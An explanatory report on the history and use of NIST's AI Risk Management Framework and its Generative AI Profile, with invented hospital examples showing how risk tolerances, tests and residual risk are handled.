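# AI risk management standards: from NIST's 2019 plan to the AI Risk Management Framework

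## How a 2019 standards plan and an act of Congress led to the framework

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It gives organisations that design, buy or use artificial intelligence a method for identifying what harm a system might do and deciding how to deal with it. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. About three and a half years earlier, in a plan the president had ordered, NIST had named risk management as one of nine areas of AI standards. Congress acted between the plan and the framework, and played a larger part in the framework's creation than the plan did.

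### NIST, standards and risk

In NIST's governing statute, the U.S. Congress describes the agency as a laboratory for science, engineering, technology and measurement. NIST calls itself "nonregulatory" in an August 2019 press release, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. A firm that ignores NIST's advice therefore does not break any NIST rule, and the advice has an effect only to the extent that companies, agencies and lawmakers adopt it.

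Much of that advice concerns standards. NIST's August 2019 plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, uses a definition from an international guide to the vocabulary of standardisation. It defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Some standards apply across many industries, while others serve one sector, such as healthcare or transport. In the United States, private organisations do most of the drafting, and federal agencies contribute expertise and state their own needs. The resulting voluntary consensus standards become binding only when an agency writes them into a regulation or a buyer writes them into a contract.

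In 2019, NIST discussed at length the difficulty of timing AI standards. Standards written too early may not fit the technology, because too few people understand it yet, but if a standards body waits too long, established firms may have already built around their own solutions and have no reason to change.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be good or bad. For harms, it treats risk as a function of the harm's size and likelihood but does not specify a formula. It also quotes the general international standard ISO 31000, which defines risk management as the coordinated activities by which an organisation directs and controls itself with regard to risk.

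A notice that NIST placed in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, more concretely describes managing a risk as identifying it, assessing it, responding to it and communicating it to others. The response can be to avoid, mitigate, share, transfer or accept the risk. For example, a bank considering software to screen loan applications might learn that the software too often rejects sound applicants from one district. The bank could avoid the risk by not buying the software, or mitigate it by having staff re-examine the rejections. It could share or transfer part of the financial risk through its contract with the vendor or through insurance. It could also accept the risk and go ahead, preferably after telling the people concerned.

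### The executive order and the nine areas

President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019. Most of the order deals with research budgets, access to federal data and training. Section 6(d) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue, through NIST, a plan for how federal agencies should take part in developing AI standards and the tools that go with them, with the aim of "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". The plan had to cover three matters:

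- the government's priority needs for AI standardisation;
- the standards bodies that federal agencies should join;
- the opportunities for, and challenges to, US leadership in the field.

The order does not mention risk management.

NIST asked the public for information on 1 May 2019 and held a workshop on 30 May. It released a draft on 2 July and says more than 40 organisations commented on it. It submitted the finished plan on 9 August, one day before the deadline. The plan's nine areas of focus are terminology and concepts, data and knowledge, metrics, networking, safety, people's interaction with AI, methods for testing and reporting performance, trustworthiness, and risk management.

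In its table of nine areas, NIST's 2019 plan marked risk management standards as both "available" and "being developed". The text below the table said that efforts to standardise AI safety, risk management and some aspects of trustworthiness were "in their formative stages", and that research was especially needed to give this work a strong technical basis. The two descriptions are mostly consistent, because the footnotes explain that "available" meant only that standards bodies had approved some standards in the area. The example for risk management is ISO/IEC 27005, a standard on information security risk, so a general method existed but not yet one made for AI. An organisation could use ISO/IEC 27005 to think about the theft of the data behind its AI system, but the standard would help less with a system that leaks nothing and still treats people unfairly.

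NIST proposed a modest remedy. Its second recommendation, on research into trustworthiness, has four parts. In one, NIST called for research "to inform standardization of risk management strategies", including how to identify, monitor and mitigate risks, and suggested "research funding agencies" as the lead. This was the only part for which NIST did not name the Department of Commerce, its own parent department, among the leads.

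NIST also wrote that standards can guide the evaluation of risks, but that system owners and users determine which risks they will accept, mitigate or avoid, within existing regulations and policies. The AI RMF likewise does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

NIST expected an AI-specific standard to come from the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in October 2017. An appendix to the plan lists "ISO/IEC NP 23894", on AI risk management, among the committee's projects. NP stands for new proposal, a stage before a working draft. The plan does not recommend that NIST write a risk framework itself.

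### What Congress ordered

In a report of 16 July 2020 on the spending bill for 2021, the House Appropriations Committee recommended at least $10 million more for NIST's AI research than in the previous year. Out of that increase, it directed NIST to set up a process with outside stakeholders to identify the steps towards a framework for managing risks to the "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness of AI systems". NIST was to establish the process and a timeline within 180 days of the bill's enactment, then update the committee twice a year until the framework was final and public. The committee also commended NIST for the 2019 plan, encouraged it to carry out its recommendations "as appropriate" and asked for a progress report.

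Congress then put the framework itself into law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Its section 5301 now stands at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1 in the U.S. Code, *Standards for artificial intelligence*. The section gives NIST general duties, among them to support the development of technical standards for trustworthy AI and of ways to test for bias. Subsection (c) deals with the framework. Not later than two years after 1 January 2021, the director of NIST "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems. The director must do so in collaboration with public and private organisations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The framework has to:

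1. identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures and processes for developing trustworthy AI systems, for assessing their trustworthiness and for mitigating their risks;
2. set out common definitions and descriptions of what makes up trustworthiness, among them safety, security, robustness, privacy, fairness, ethics, bias, transparency, explainability, interpretability, verification and validation;
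3. provide case studies of how organisations have implemented it;
4. fit in with international standards where that is appropriate;
5. build on voluntary consensus standards and on the best practices of industry;
6. not prescribe or require particular information or communications technology products or services.

Congress put ethics, fairness and privacy in the same list as safety and security, and asked NIST for common definitions of them all. NIST's 2019 plan had listed accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security as matters for trustworthiness standards. It had put societal and ethical considerations, governance and privacy in a separate table of "non-technical" standards. For the societal and ethical ones, NIST had doubted whether there was yet enough scientific and technical basis to write standards.

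NIST delivered less on case studies, at least at first. The 2023 document's table of contents lists no chapter on them. On the day of publication, NIST encouraged organisations to develop and share profiles of how they would use the framework in their own settings, but such profiles can describe planned use as well as actual experience.

The Act requires NIST to produce a voluntary framework and does not require anyone, including federal agencies, to follow it. Representative Lieu's bill of May 2026, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would change that for the agencies. The Act also requires NIST to update the framework, and NIST notes on its page for *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) that a revised version is in progress.

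### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST opened the work with a request for information in the Federal Register on 29 July 2021. It first set a deadline of 19 August, which NIST later moved to 15 September. The request contains a fairly complete sketch of the document that NIST had in mind, in the form of eight attributes. The framework should:

- come out of an open process that seeks consensus;
- provide common definitions;
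- use language that senior executives can follow and practitioners can still work with;
- suit organisations of any size and sector;
- offer a catalogue of outcomes and approaches in place of uniform requirements;
- fit into an organisation's wider risk management;
- be consistent, where possible, with other approaches to AI risk;
- remain open to revision.

NIST said it would develop the AI framework the same way it had developed its Cybersecurity Framework, for critical infrastructure, and its Privacy Framework. Both were voluntary documents that NIST had developed with outside participants.

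According to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, a notice by the law firm Wiley, NIST held its first workshop on 19–21 October 2021, released a concept paper on 13 December and published a first full draft on 17 March 2022. It took comments on that draft until 29 April. The second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), is dated 18 August 2022.

NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, together with a companion Playbook of suggested actions and a roadmap for further work. This was 25 days after the two-year mark in the Act, but NIST had already given early 2023 as its goal when it published the concept paper. NIST may not have missed a legal deadline, because the Act directed its director to "work to develop" a framework within two years and did not explicitly require publication by then.

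By NIST's count, the published text reflects about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. That is about six times as many organisations as commented on the draft plan in 2019. There were also three workshops and many smaller meetings. These numbers are good evidence that the process was open, but weaker evidence of consensus, because they don't show which comments changed the text or how many contributors were satisfied with the result.

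### How much the framework owes to the plan

Some of the evidence suggests one continuous process, in which NIST found a gap in 2019 and filled it in 2023. NIST had said publicly that AI risk management lacked mature standards, and a year later a congressional committee asked for a framework in language very close to that of the executive order and the plan. The committee clearly knew the plan, which it praised on the same page.

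But the committee's stated reasons did not include the plan; they were the economic, security and societal impacts of AI, the importance of US leadership, and a need for coordination between government and stakeholders. The idea of using standards to address AI risk also predated the plan. In the plan, NIST pointed to a 2018 white paper on the subject from the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

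The larger difference is in who would do the work. In 2019 NIST expected standards bodies to write the standards and research funders to support the groundwork, with federal agencies participating at whatever level suited them. Congress instead assigned the writing to NIST. The AI RMF is therefore a government agency's guidance, written after wide consultation, and not a voluntary consensus standard as the plan used the term. The two approaches are compatible, because the Act tells NIST to draw on consensus standards and to align with international ones where appropriate. Still, a reader of the plan in August 2019 would have expected the AI-specific guidance to come from ISO and IEC.

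The progress report that the House committee had requested from NIST, *A Report to Congress*, dated 1 March 2022, listed the framework mandate among the steps taken to implement the plan. This is limited evidence that the framework grew out of the plan, since an agency has every reason to count whatever it can in a progress report. NIST also placed the mandate under the first recommendation, on knowledge, leadership and coordination among agencies, and introduced it as something the defence act "explicitly directed". Under the second recommendation, where the plan had asked for research on risk management strategies, NIST reported new work on explainability, bias, security, user trust and evaluation, all of which bears on risk, but no project on risk management as such. NIST's survey of federal agencies about AI standards, included in the same report, is better evidence that the need was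 real, because several respondents named risk management among the needs that agencies had in common.

NIST described the relationship more exactly in its July 2021 Federal Register notice. It called its work on the framework "consistent with" the 2019 plan and with the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that issued its final report in 2021. In the next paragraph, it said Congress had directed the work, citing both the House committee's report and section 5301. NIST also gives the Act more weight than the plan in the opening pages of the AI RMF. It presents the framework's goal "as directed by" the 2020 Act, and in describing the wider background it lists the Act first, the commission second and the plan third.

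On this evidence, the plan helped prepare for the framework but did not cause it. NIST had already identified the gap, consulted many of the interested parties and concluded that owners and users should decide which risks to bear. Congress then instructed NIST to write a framework, set the timetable and listed the required contents. The project that NIST had listed as a new proposal in 2019 continued separately, and ISO and IEC published it in 2023 as ISO/IEC 23894.

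## Applying the AI Risk Management Framework with its Playbook

The AI RMF has two parts. In Part 1, NIST defines risk and describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Part 2 contains the Core, a list of outcomes for an organisation to reach in managing its AI risks. The Playbook, which NIST maintains online, suggests ways of reaching each outcome. Neither document gives a figure for acceptable risk. Organisations have to set their own, and this is the main objection to the framework.

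### Risk and the seven characteristics

The AI RMF defines risk as probability combined with magnitude but gives no formula. The Playbook's guidance on policies, under *Govern*, describes a typical calculation in which an organisation multiplies impact by likelihood and places the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. But if a hospital rates both quantities from 1 to 5, a rare but deadly failure (likelihood 1, impact 5) gets the same score as a frequent and trivial one (likelihood 5, impact 1). The framework partly corrects for this weakness by giving the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death.

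Some risks are hard to measure. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, gives several reasons: experts do not agree on reliable metrics, developers may not disclose how they measured risk, and laboratory results may not hold in real use. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

Trustworthiness has seven characteristics in the AI RMF. Most of them have a counterpart in the 2019 plan.

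| AI RMF (2023) | Meaning in brief | Closest term in the 2019 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and continues to do so | Accuracy, reliability |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Safety |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attacks and copes with unexpected events | Security, resiliency |
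| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its outcomes | None in the main list |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Explainability |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data | None in the main list |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Objectivity, in part |

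NIST kept six of the plan's seven terms in some form and dropped objectivity. Fairness only partly replaces it, because NIST acknowledges that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures. NIST also notes that a system can make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. In 2019 NIST named accountability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI in a text box but left it out of the main list, and it treated privacy separately. By 2023 both had the same standing as safety and security.

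Of the seven characteristics, NIST considers validity and reliability necessary for the rest, and relates accountability and transparency to all the others. Improving one characteristic can weaken another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST writes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not resolve it, because the right balance depends on the values at stake. It therefore calls for human judgment in choosing the metrics and their exact threshold values.

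### The Core and the Playbook

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function has categories, and each category has numbered outcomes called subcategories, so MEASURE 2.6 is the sixth subcategory in the second category of Measure. Version 1.0 has 19 categories and 72 subcategories in total. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13.

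An organisation may work on all 72 subcategories or select the ones it needs. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, continue with Map, then move to Measure or Manage. Once the governance structure exists, they may take the functions in any order, and they should return to earlier work as they learn more.

The Playbook has an entry for each subcategory, with four parts under the outcome itself. The entry for MAP 1.5, in NIST's *Map*, is a good example. The outcome is that the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. The entry then contains:

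- "About", which explains the idea. Here NIST advises that decisions on whether to proceed should remain independent of stakeholders' financial or reputational interests, and that an organisation may consider a "no-go" if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult.
- "Suggested Actions", six in this case. One is to identify a maximum tolerance above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will retire it early.
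- "Transparency and Documentation", a set of questions to answer in writing, such as how the organisation arrived at that maximum, with links to further resources.
- "References", a reading list.

NIST's *Playbook FAQ* rejects using the Playbook as a checklist. NIST does not expect users to review or carry out every suggestion, and the Playbook's main page invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them. NIST made the suggestions specific but not so detailed that they prescribe a method. It also deliberately repeated material across categories so that readers could use one entry without searching through others, which means that someone who ticked off the whole Playbook would count some work twice. Even a completed list would not show that a system is safe, because an organisation could complete it while documenting a very high risk tolerance.

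### A worked example: the sepsis alert

In this invented example, a hospital admits 50,000 patients a year, and 2,000 of them (4%) have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital wants to buy software that calculates a risk score from each patient's records and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold.

The hospital starts with Govern, where the board and senior managers decide on policies and responsibilities. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks", and the board makes the chief medical officer responsible for the alert's clinical risk. The board also rules that no clinical AI system goes live until people who neither built nor bought it have tested it on the hospital's own patients. The hospital then has written policies, a list of roles and an entry in its inventory of AI systems, which GOVERN 1.6 covers. Because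 the software comes from a vendor, GOVERN 6.2 also applies, so the hospital writes down how nurses will screen patients if the alert fails.

Under Map, a team of doctors, nurses, data specialists and patient representatives decides what the alert is for and whom it could harm. They also consider whether a simpler method, such as a paper screening form, would do. The team notes that a missed case can delay treatment and lead to death, while a false alarm takes up staff time and may lead nurses to ignore later alerts. MAP 5.1 calls for documenting the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", and MAP 1.5 calls for documenting the risk tolerance. With the chief medical officer's approval, the team records a tolerance of 200 missed cases a year, or 10% of all sepsis cases.

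The team should also find out how many cases staff miss or catch late without the software. NIST notes that systems meant to support or replace human work need some human baseline for comparison. A doctor may still notice an illness that the alert misses. The hospital can then make its first decision on whether to go ahead.

It decides to continue and moves to Measure. The board's rule about independent testers fits MEASURE 1.3, which provides for assessors from outside the front-line development team. The testers run the software on a year of past records without showing alerts to anyone. It catches 85% of the sepsis cases and misses 300. It also raises false alarms for 4,800 of the 48,000 patients without sepsis, or 10%. Under MEASURE 2.6, a safe system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". The alert fails because its 300 misses exceed the tolerance of 200. The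 testers' report describes the data, the metrics, the results and any risk they could not measure.

The hospital now turns to Manage, in which the responsible managers choose a response. The chief medical officer picks mitigation from the options listed in MANAGE 1.3 and asks the vendor to lower the alert threshold so that the software reacts to weaker signs of sepsis. The testers then repeat the Measure step.

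| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 1,700 (85%) | 1,840 (92%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 300 (15%) | 160 (8%) |
| False alarms | 4,800 (10%) | 8,640 (18%) |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 26% | 18% |
| Within the tolerance of 200 misses | No | Yes |

The lower threshold meets the tolerance. With it, the software catches 140 more cases but raises 3,840 more false alarms, or about 27 for each extra case. False alarms rise from about 13 to about 24 a day. The testers should also check whether the 160 missed cases are concentrated in one group of patients, which the total would not show. MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, covers that check.

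Under MANAGE 1.1, the hospital then decides whether deployment should proceed. If the chief medical officer approves it, the hospital records the remaining misses and false alarms as residual risk, meaning the risk left after risk treatment, and tells the wards about them. It also sets up monitoring (MANAGE 4.1) and gives someone the power to switch the alert off (MANAGE 2.4).

The framework does not determine whether 140 more detected cases justify 3,840 more false alarms. The hospital decided this when it limited misses to 200 and set no limit on false alarms. If it had also capped false alarms at 6,000, neither threshold would have passed, and the hospital would have had to find better software, use a different screening method or decide not to proceed. If it had tolerated 300 misses, it could have kept the original threshold. A hospital could follow the framework and reach any of these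 three decisions from the same test results.

### Whether an organisation should set its own limit

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes formal permits for high-risk AI, mainly criticises the framework because an organisation can fully comply with it and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify aircraft as airworthy rather than just asking airlines to describe their risks.

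ATP, a trade association for test publishers, had earlier recommended separate tiers for low, moderate and high risk, and it pointed out that the final framework has none. In its comments on the second draft, the ACLU (2022), a US civil liberties organisation, urged NIST to address the incentives of profit-seeking organisations. It also asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all, and wanted affected communities to be "key decision-makers", not only consultants.

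The sepsis alert shows why incentives matter. Patients suffer from the missed cases and nurses deal with the false alarms, but senior managers approve the limit and control the budget for extra staff. The published framework includes non-AI alternatives in MANAGE 2.1 and feedback from affected communities in several places, but MEASURE 1.3 provides for consulting those communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation's risk tolerance can therefore also determine how much it consults the people at risk.

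NIST argues for flexibility because acceptable risk depends on how a system is used and changes with technology and social norms. For example, a limit on missed sepsis cases would be irrelevant to a chatbot that answers questions about parking. NIST says organisations should still follow the existing rules of their sector or profession on risk tolerance, and define a "reasonable" tolerance only where no such guidelines exist. It concedes that where people cannot yet work out how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not be ready for use.

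Another reason, which the comparison with aviation leaves out, is that NIST has no legal power to license AI systems or prohibit their use, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Buyers and courts could refer to a number in a voluntary document, but it would not be a permit.

In the framework's one passage about stopping, NIST writes that where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks that are present. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), written by a group of researchers, supported leaving risk tolerance to context and urged NIST to keep an earlier version of this passage, which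 applied to systems with "the highest risk". The final wording is broader because a system need not be among the riskiest to be unacceptable, but someone still has to judge what is unacceptable.

It is unclear how the passage applies to the sepsis alert. Untreated sepsis is a severe harm, but patients would develop it with or without the software. Whether the alert makes things worse depends on how well staff detect sepsis without it, and on whether they become less watchful once they have it. The passage is more useful in a clearer case, such as software that recommends fatal doses of a drug.

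Later authors disagree about who should set the risk tolerance. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) welcomes the framework's approach because it keeps authority with the organisation that uses the system rather than the company that built the underlying model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which covers developers of the most advanced AI, argues that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do so, it recommends that developers at least state their tolerance openly. Otherwise, developers set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders cannot tell what it is.

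Some evidence suggests that companies do not set risk limits carefully when left to themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one advanced developer's safety framework 0% for its process of defining risk tolerance and 34% for turning that tolerance into measurable indicators and targets. It found no sign that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable, or had compared its approach with norms in other industries. The assessment covers the developer's own safety framework, not its use of the AI RMF, so it provides little evidence about hospitals or banks. But it does show that a company can publish detailed thresholds without explaining why the risk below them is acceptable.

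Outside experts could add limits to NIST's structure as a compromise. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) does this for models with many uses. Under MAP 1.5, it recommends policies on unacceptable-risk thresholds, citing NIST's passage on stopping as support. The thresholds may be numerical or qualitative and should reflect widely recognised ideas of unacceptable risk as well as the organisation's own tolerance.

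The critics are right that following the AI RMF does not amount to permission to deploy a system. But the framework does have a decision rule, although they say it has none. MEASURE 2.6 requires that the remaining risk not exceed the tolerance. The framework does not give a number for that tolerance, so the critics' objection is strongest where no regulator, professional body or independent expert helps to choose one.

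### How the process can fail

An organisation can have extensive AI policies and no measurements to support them. NIST writes in the Playbook entry for GOVERN 1.2 that policies should reflect an understanding of the metrics and tests needed to support them. If the hospital's policy requires the sepsis alert to be "safe and fair" but staff review only the alerts they receive, they will find many false alarms and no missed cases, because a missed case produces no alert. To count missed cases, someone has to check the records of patients who had sepsis for those the software did not flag.

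Another failure is to set the tolerance after seeing the results. If the hospital learns that the alert misses 300 cases and only then writes down a tolerance of 300, its file will still contain a tolerance, a test and a passing result, as it would if the tolerance had been set first. A tolerance can change for good reason, and NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's guidance on responding to risks, suggests that organisations regularly review their tolerances and adjust them in light of monitoring. The hospital can distinguish such a revision from a tolerance fitted to the results by recording and dating its tolerance before the test. Whenever it adopts a new one, it can keep the old figure, along with the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it.

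Risks can also end up without an owner. AI Village, a community of security researchers and data scientists, warned NIST of this in its response to the 2021 request for information. Responsibility for AI is spread across security, IT, data science, product and compliance teams, it wrote, so it is unclear who will create and run an organisation's risk framework. GOVERN 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication, but it lets the organisation decide which department is responsible.

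In the hospital, the IT department runs the alert, the vendor adjusts the threshold, nursing managers hear the complaints about false alarms, and the quality department counts sepsis deaths. Each sees part of the problem, so all four can do their jobs correctly while nurses gradually stop responding to the alert, unless the chief medical officer is responsible for false alarms as well as missed cases. A simple check is to ask the night staff who has the authority to switch the alert off.

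## Using the Generative AI Profile while the framework is being revised

The sepsis alert produces a score, and the hospital can count how often the score is wrong. A model that writes text can fail in more ways. It may invent an allergy, reveal another patient's details or follow an instruction hidden in a document. NIST wrote the AI RMF to cover any AI system, and in July 2024 it added the Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and other content.

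### Where the Profile came from

A profile applies the AI RMF's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A hospital could write one for its own wards. NIST published the Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1, as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile is cross-sectoral because banks, schools and hospitals may all use the same technology. It leaves the framework's outcomes unchanged and adds risks to look for and actions to take.

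The Profile began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and the final text on 26 July. According to *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft listed 12 risks and more than 400 possible actions. The final text also lists 12 risks but roughly half as many actions, "just over 200" according to NIST's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

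President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST had already finished the Profile, which was voluntary in any case, and did not withdraw it. NIST still listed the Profile on its framework page in June 2026.

### The twelve risks

NIST chose risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

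| Risk | Meaning in brief |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence, often called "hallucination" |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, stereotyping, or advice on self-harm and crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about private facts |
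| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing power, with its energy demand and emissions |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, or outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of false or misleading content, by accident or on purpose |
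| Information security | Easier hacking with AI, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from outside suppliers that the user cannot trace or check |

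The risks overlap. If a model invents an allergy in a patient summary, that is confabulation, and if a doctor then signs the summary without reading it, the human-AI configuration has failed too.

Some of the profile's evidence is old. NIST's discussion of biological weapons relied on studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies tested the models of 2023 and early 2024, so they provide little evidence about the models an organisation would buy in late 2026.

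### From a risk to a numbered action

Each action has a code that ties it to one subcategory of the AI RMF. In GV-1.3-002, "GV" stands for Govern, "1.3" for the subcategory GOVERN 1.3, and "002" for the second action listed there. GOVERN 1.3 covers how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance. The action is to set minimum thresholds for performance and to review them when deciding whether to deploy. NIST tags it with three risks, including confabulation, and with the type of work involved, "Governance and Oversight".

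The Profile lists 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The gaps exist partly because the public working group that advised NIST dealt only with governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). As a result, the Profile has many actions on matters such as watermarks but none under MAP 1.5, where an organisation records its risk tolerance. NIST says the framework and the Playbook still apply to generative AI, so a user should consult them for the missing subcategories.

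NIST does not expect anyone to carry out all 212 actions. Which ones are relevant depends on the type of risk, the system, the stage of its life cycle, and whether a company trains models or only uses them. A practical way to choose is to decide which of the twelve risks matter for the intended use and pick out the actions tagged with those risks. A company that only uses models can then drop the actions that only a developer could perform.

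Filtering by tag can miss relevant actions. Eighteen actions have the confabulation tag, but NIST tagged MP-2.3-001, which recommends comparing a system's output with data known to be true, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking, only with information integrity. A hospital worried about invented facts would miss two of the most useful actions if it searched only for "confabulation", so it should also read through the Measure and Map tables.

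### A worked example: discharge summaries

In this invented example, the hospital with the sepsis alert wants a model that would draft 20,000 discharge summaries a year. These summaries tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. NIST describes nearly the same case in its discussion of confabulation, where a false summary of patient information could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

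The hospital picks confabulation, data privacy and human-AI configuration as its main risks. Following GV-1.3-002, it sets its threshold before testing. No more than 100 summaries a year may leave the hospital containing a serious fabricated statement, such as a drug the patient never took.

The vendor has shown the hospital a dozen excellent summaries. MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", so the hospital draws 500 past admissions at random, has the model draft a summary for each, and asks clinicians to compare every draft with the patient's record. They find a serious fabrication in 10 drafts, or 2%. At that rate the model would produce about 400 such drafts a year. A clinician will review each draft before it goes out, and the hospital expects this review to catch 80% of the fabrications. That would leave about 80 a year, which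 is under the limit.

But 10 errors in 500 drafts is a small number to base a yearly forecast on. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of serious fabrications | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Drafts affected per year | 218 | 400 | 728 |
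| Left after review that catches 80% | 44 | 80 | 146 |
| Within the tolerance of 100 | Yes | Yes | No |

The test doesn't yet satisfy MEASURE 2.6, which the sepsis alert also had to meet, because the results are still compatible with a true figure of 146. They don't show that the model fails either. The hospital has to test more or add safeguards before it can say the tolerance is met.

More testing would take a lot of work. If the rate stayed at 2%, the hospital would need to test about 3,750 drafts in total before the high end fell to 2.5%, the rate at which review would leave exactly 100 fabrications. Improving review might take less work. If clinicians caught just over 86% of fabrications, no more than 100 would remain even at the high end. The hospital could also start with half its wards, where 10,000 drafts a year would leave about 73 fabrications at the high end. MG-1.3-001 mentions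 staged release as an option for model developers, and the same idea works for the hospital.

All of these figures assume that reviewers catch 80% of fabrications, and that rate needs its own test. If the hospital had based it on seeing reviewers catch 8 of the 10 fabrications in the sample, the interval for the catch rate would run from about 49% to 94%. At 49%, some 204 fabrications a year would get through even if the model's error rate were exactly 2%. The catch rate may also fall over time. NIST warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems, and a clinician who has read 300 accurate drafts may skim the next one. The hospital can check for this every few months by planting known errors in practice drafts that never enter a patient's record.

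### The instruction to revise the framework

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which is archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommends that the Department of Commerce, through NIST, revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

The recommendation comes under a heading about free speech and American values. The administration argues that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the media, so developers must build these systems with free expression in mind. It also wants the AI the federal government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". This reasoning is strongest for misinformation, because officials and companies can apply the word to lawful opinions they dislike. It applies less clearly to a data centre's energy use.

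There is fairly little published criticism of the instruction itself. Built In, a technology news site, calls it "paradoxical" in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect*, presumably because the government would be promoting free speech by deleting words. In *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter says that organisations relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against any risks removed from it. Those risks will exist whether or not NIST mentions them, but a team that uses the framework as its main guide is less likely to look for a harm it leaves out.

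Three of the Profile's twelve risks lie close to the three subjects:

- Information integrity covers misinformation directly. Confabulation is related, since NIST notes that misinformation can stem from it.
- Harmful bias is near DEI, but the two differ. Bias concerns how a system treats different groups of people, while the AI RMF's most explicit DEI language, in the category GOVERN 3, concerns the workforce that manages AI risks.
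- Environmental impacts are near climate change. NIST discusses energy use and carbon emissions there without using the words "climate change".

The revision could change the Profile a lot or very little. About a third of the Profile's actions are tagged for information integrity and about a quarter for harmful bias, but only four are tagged for environmental impacts. Most of the information integrity actions, however, deal with tracing and checking content, so NIST could keep them without the word "misinformation". The Action Plan names the framework but not the Profile, so it is unclear whether NIST has to change the Profile at all.

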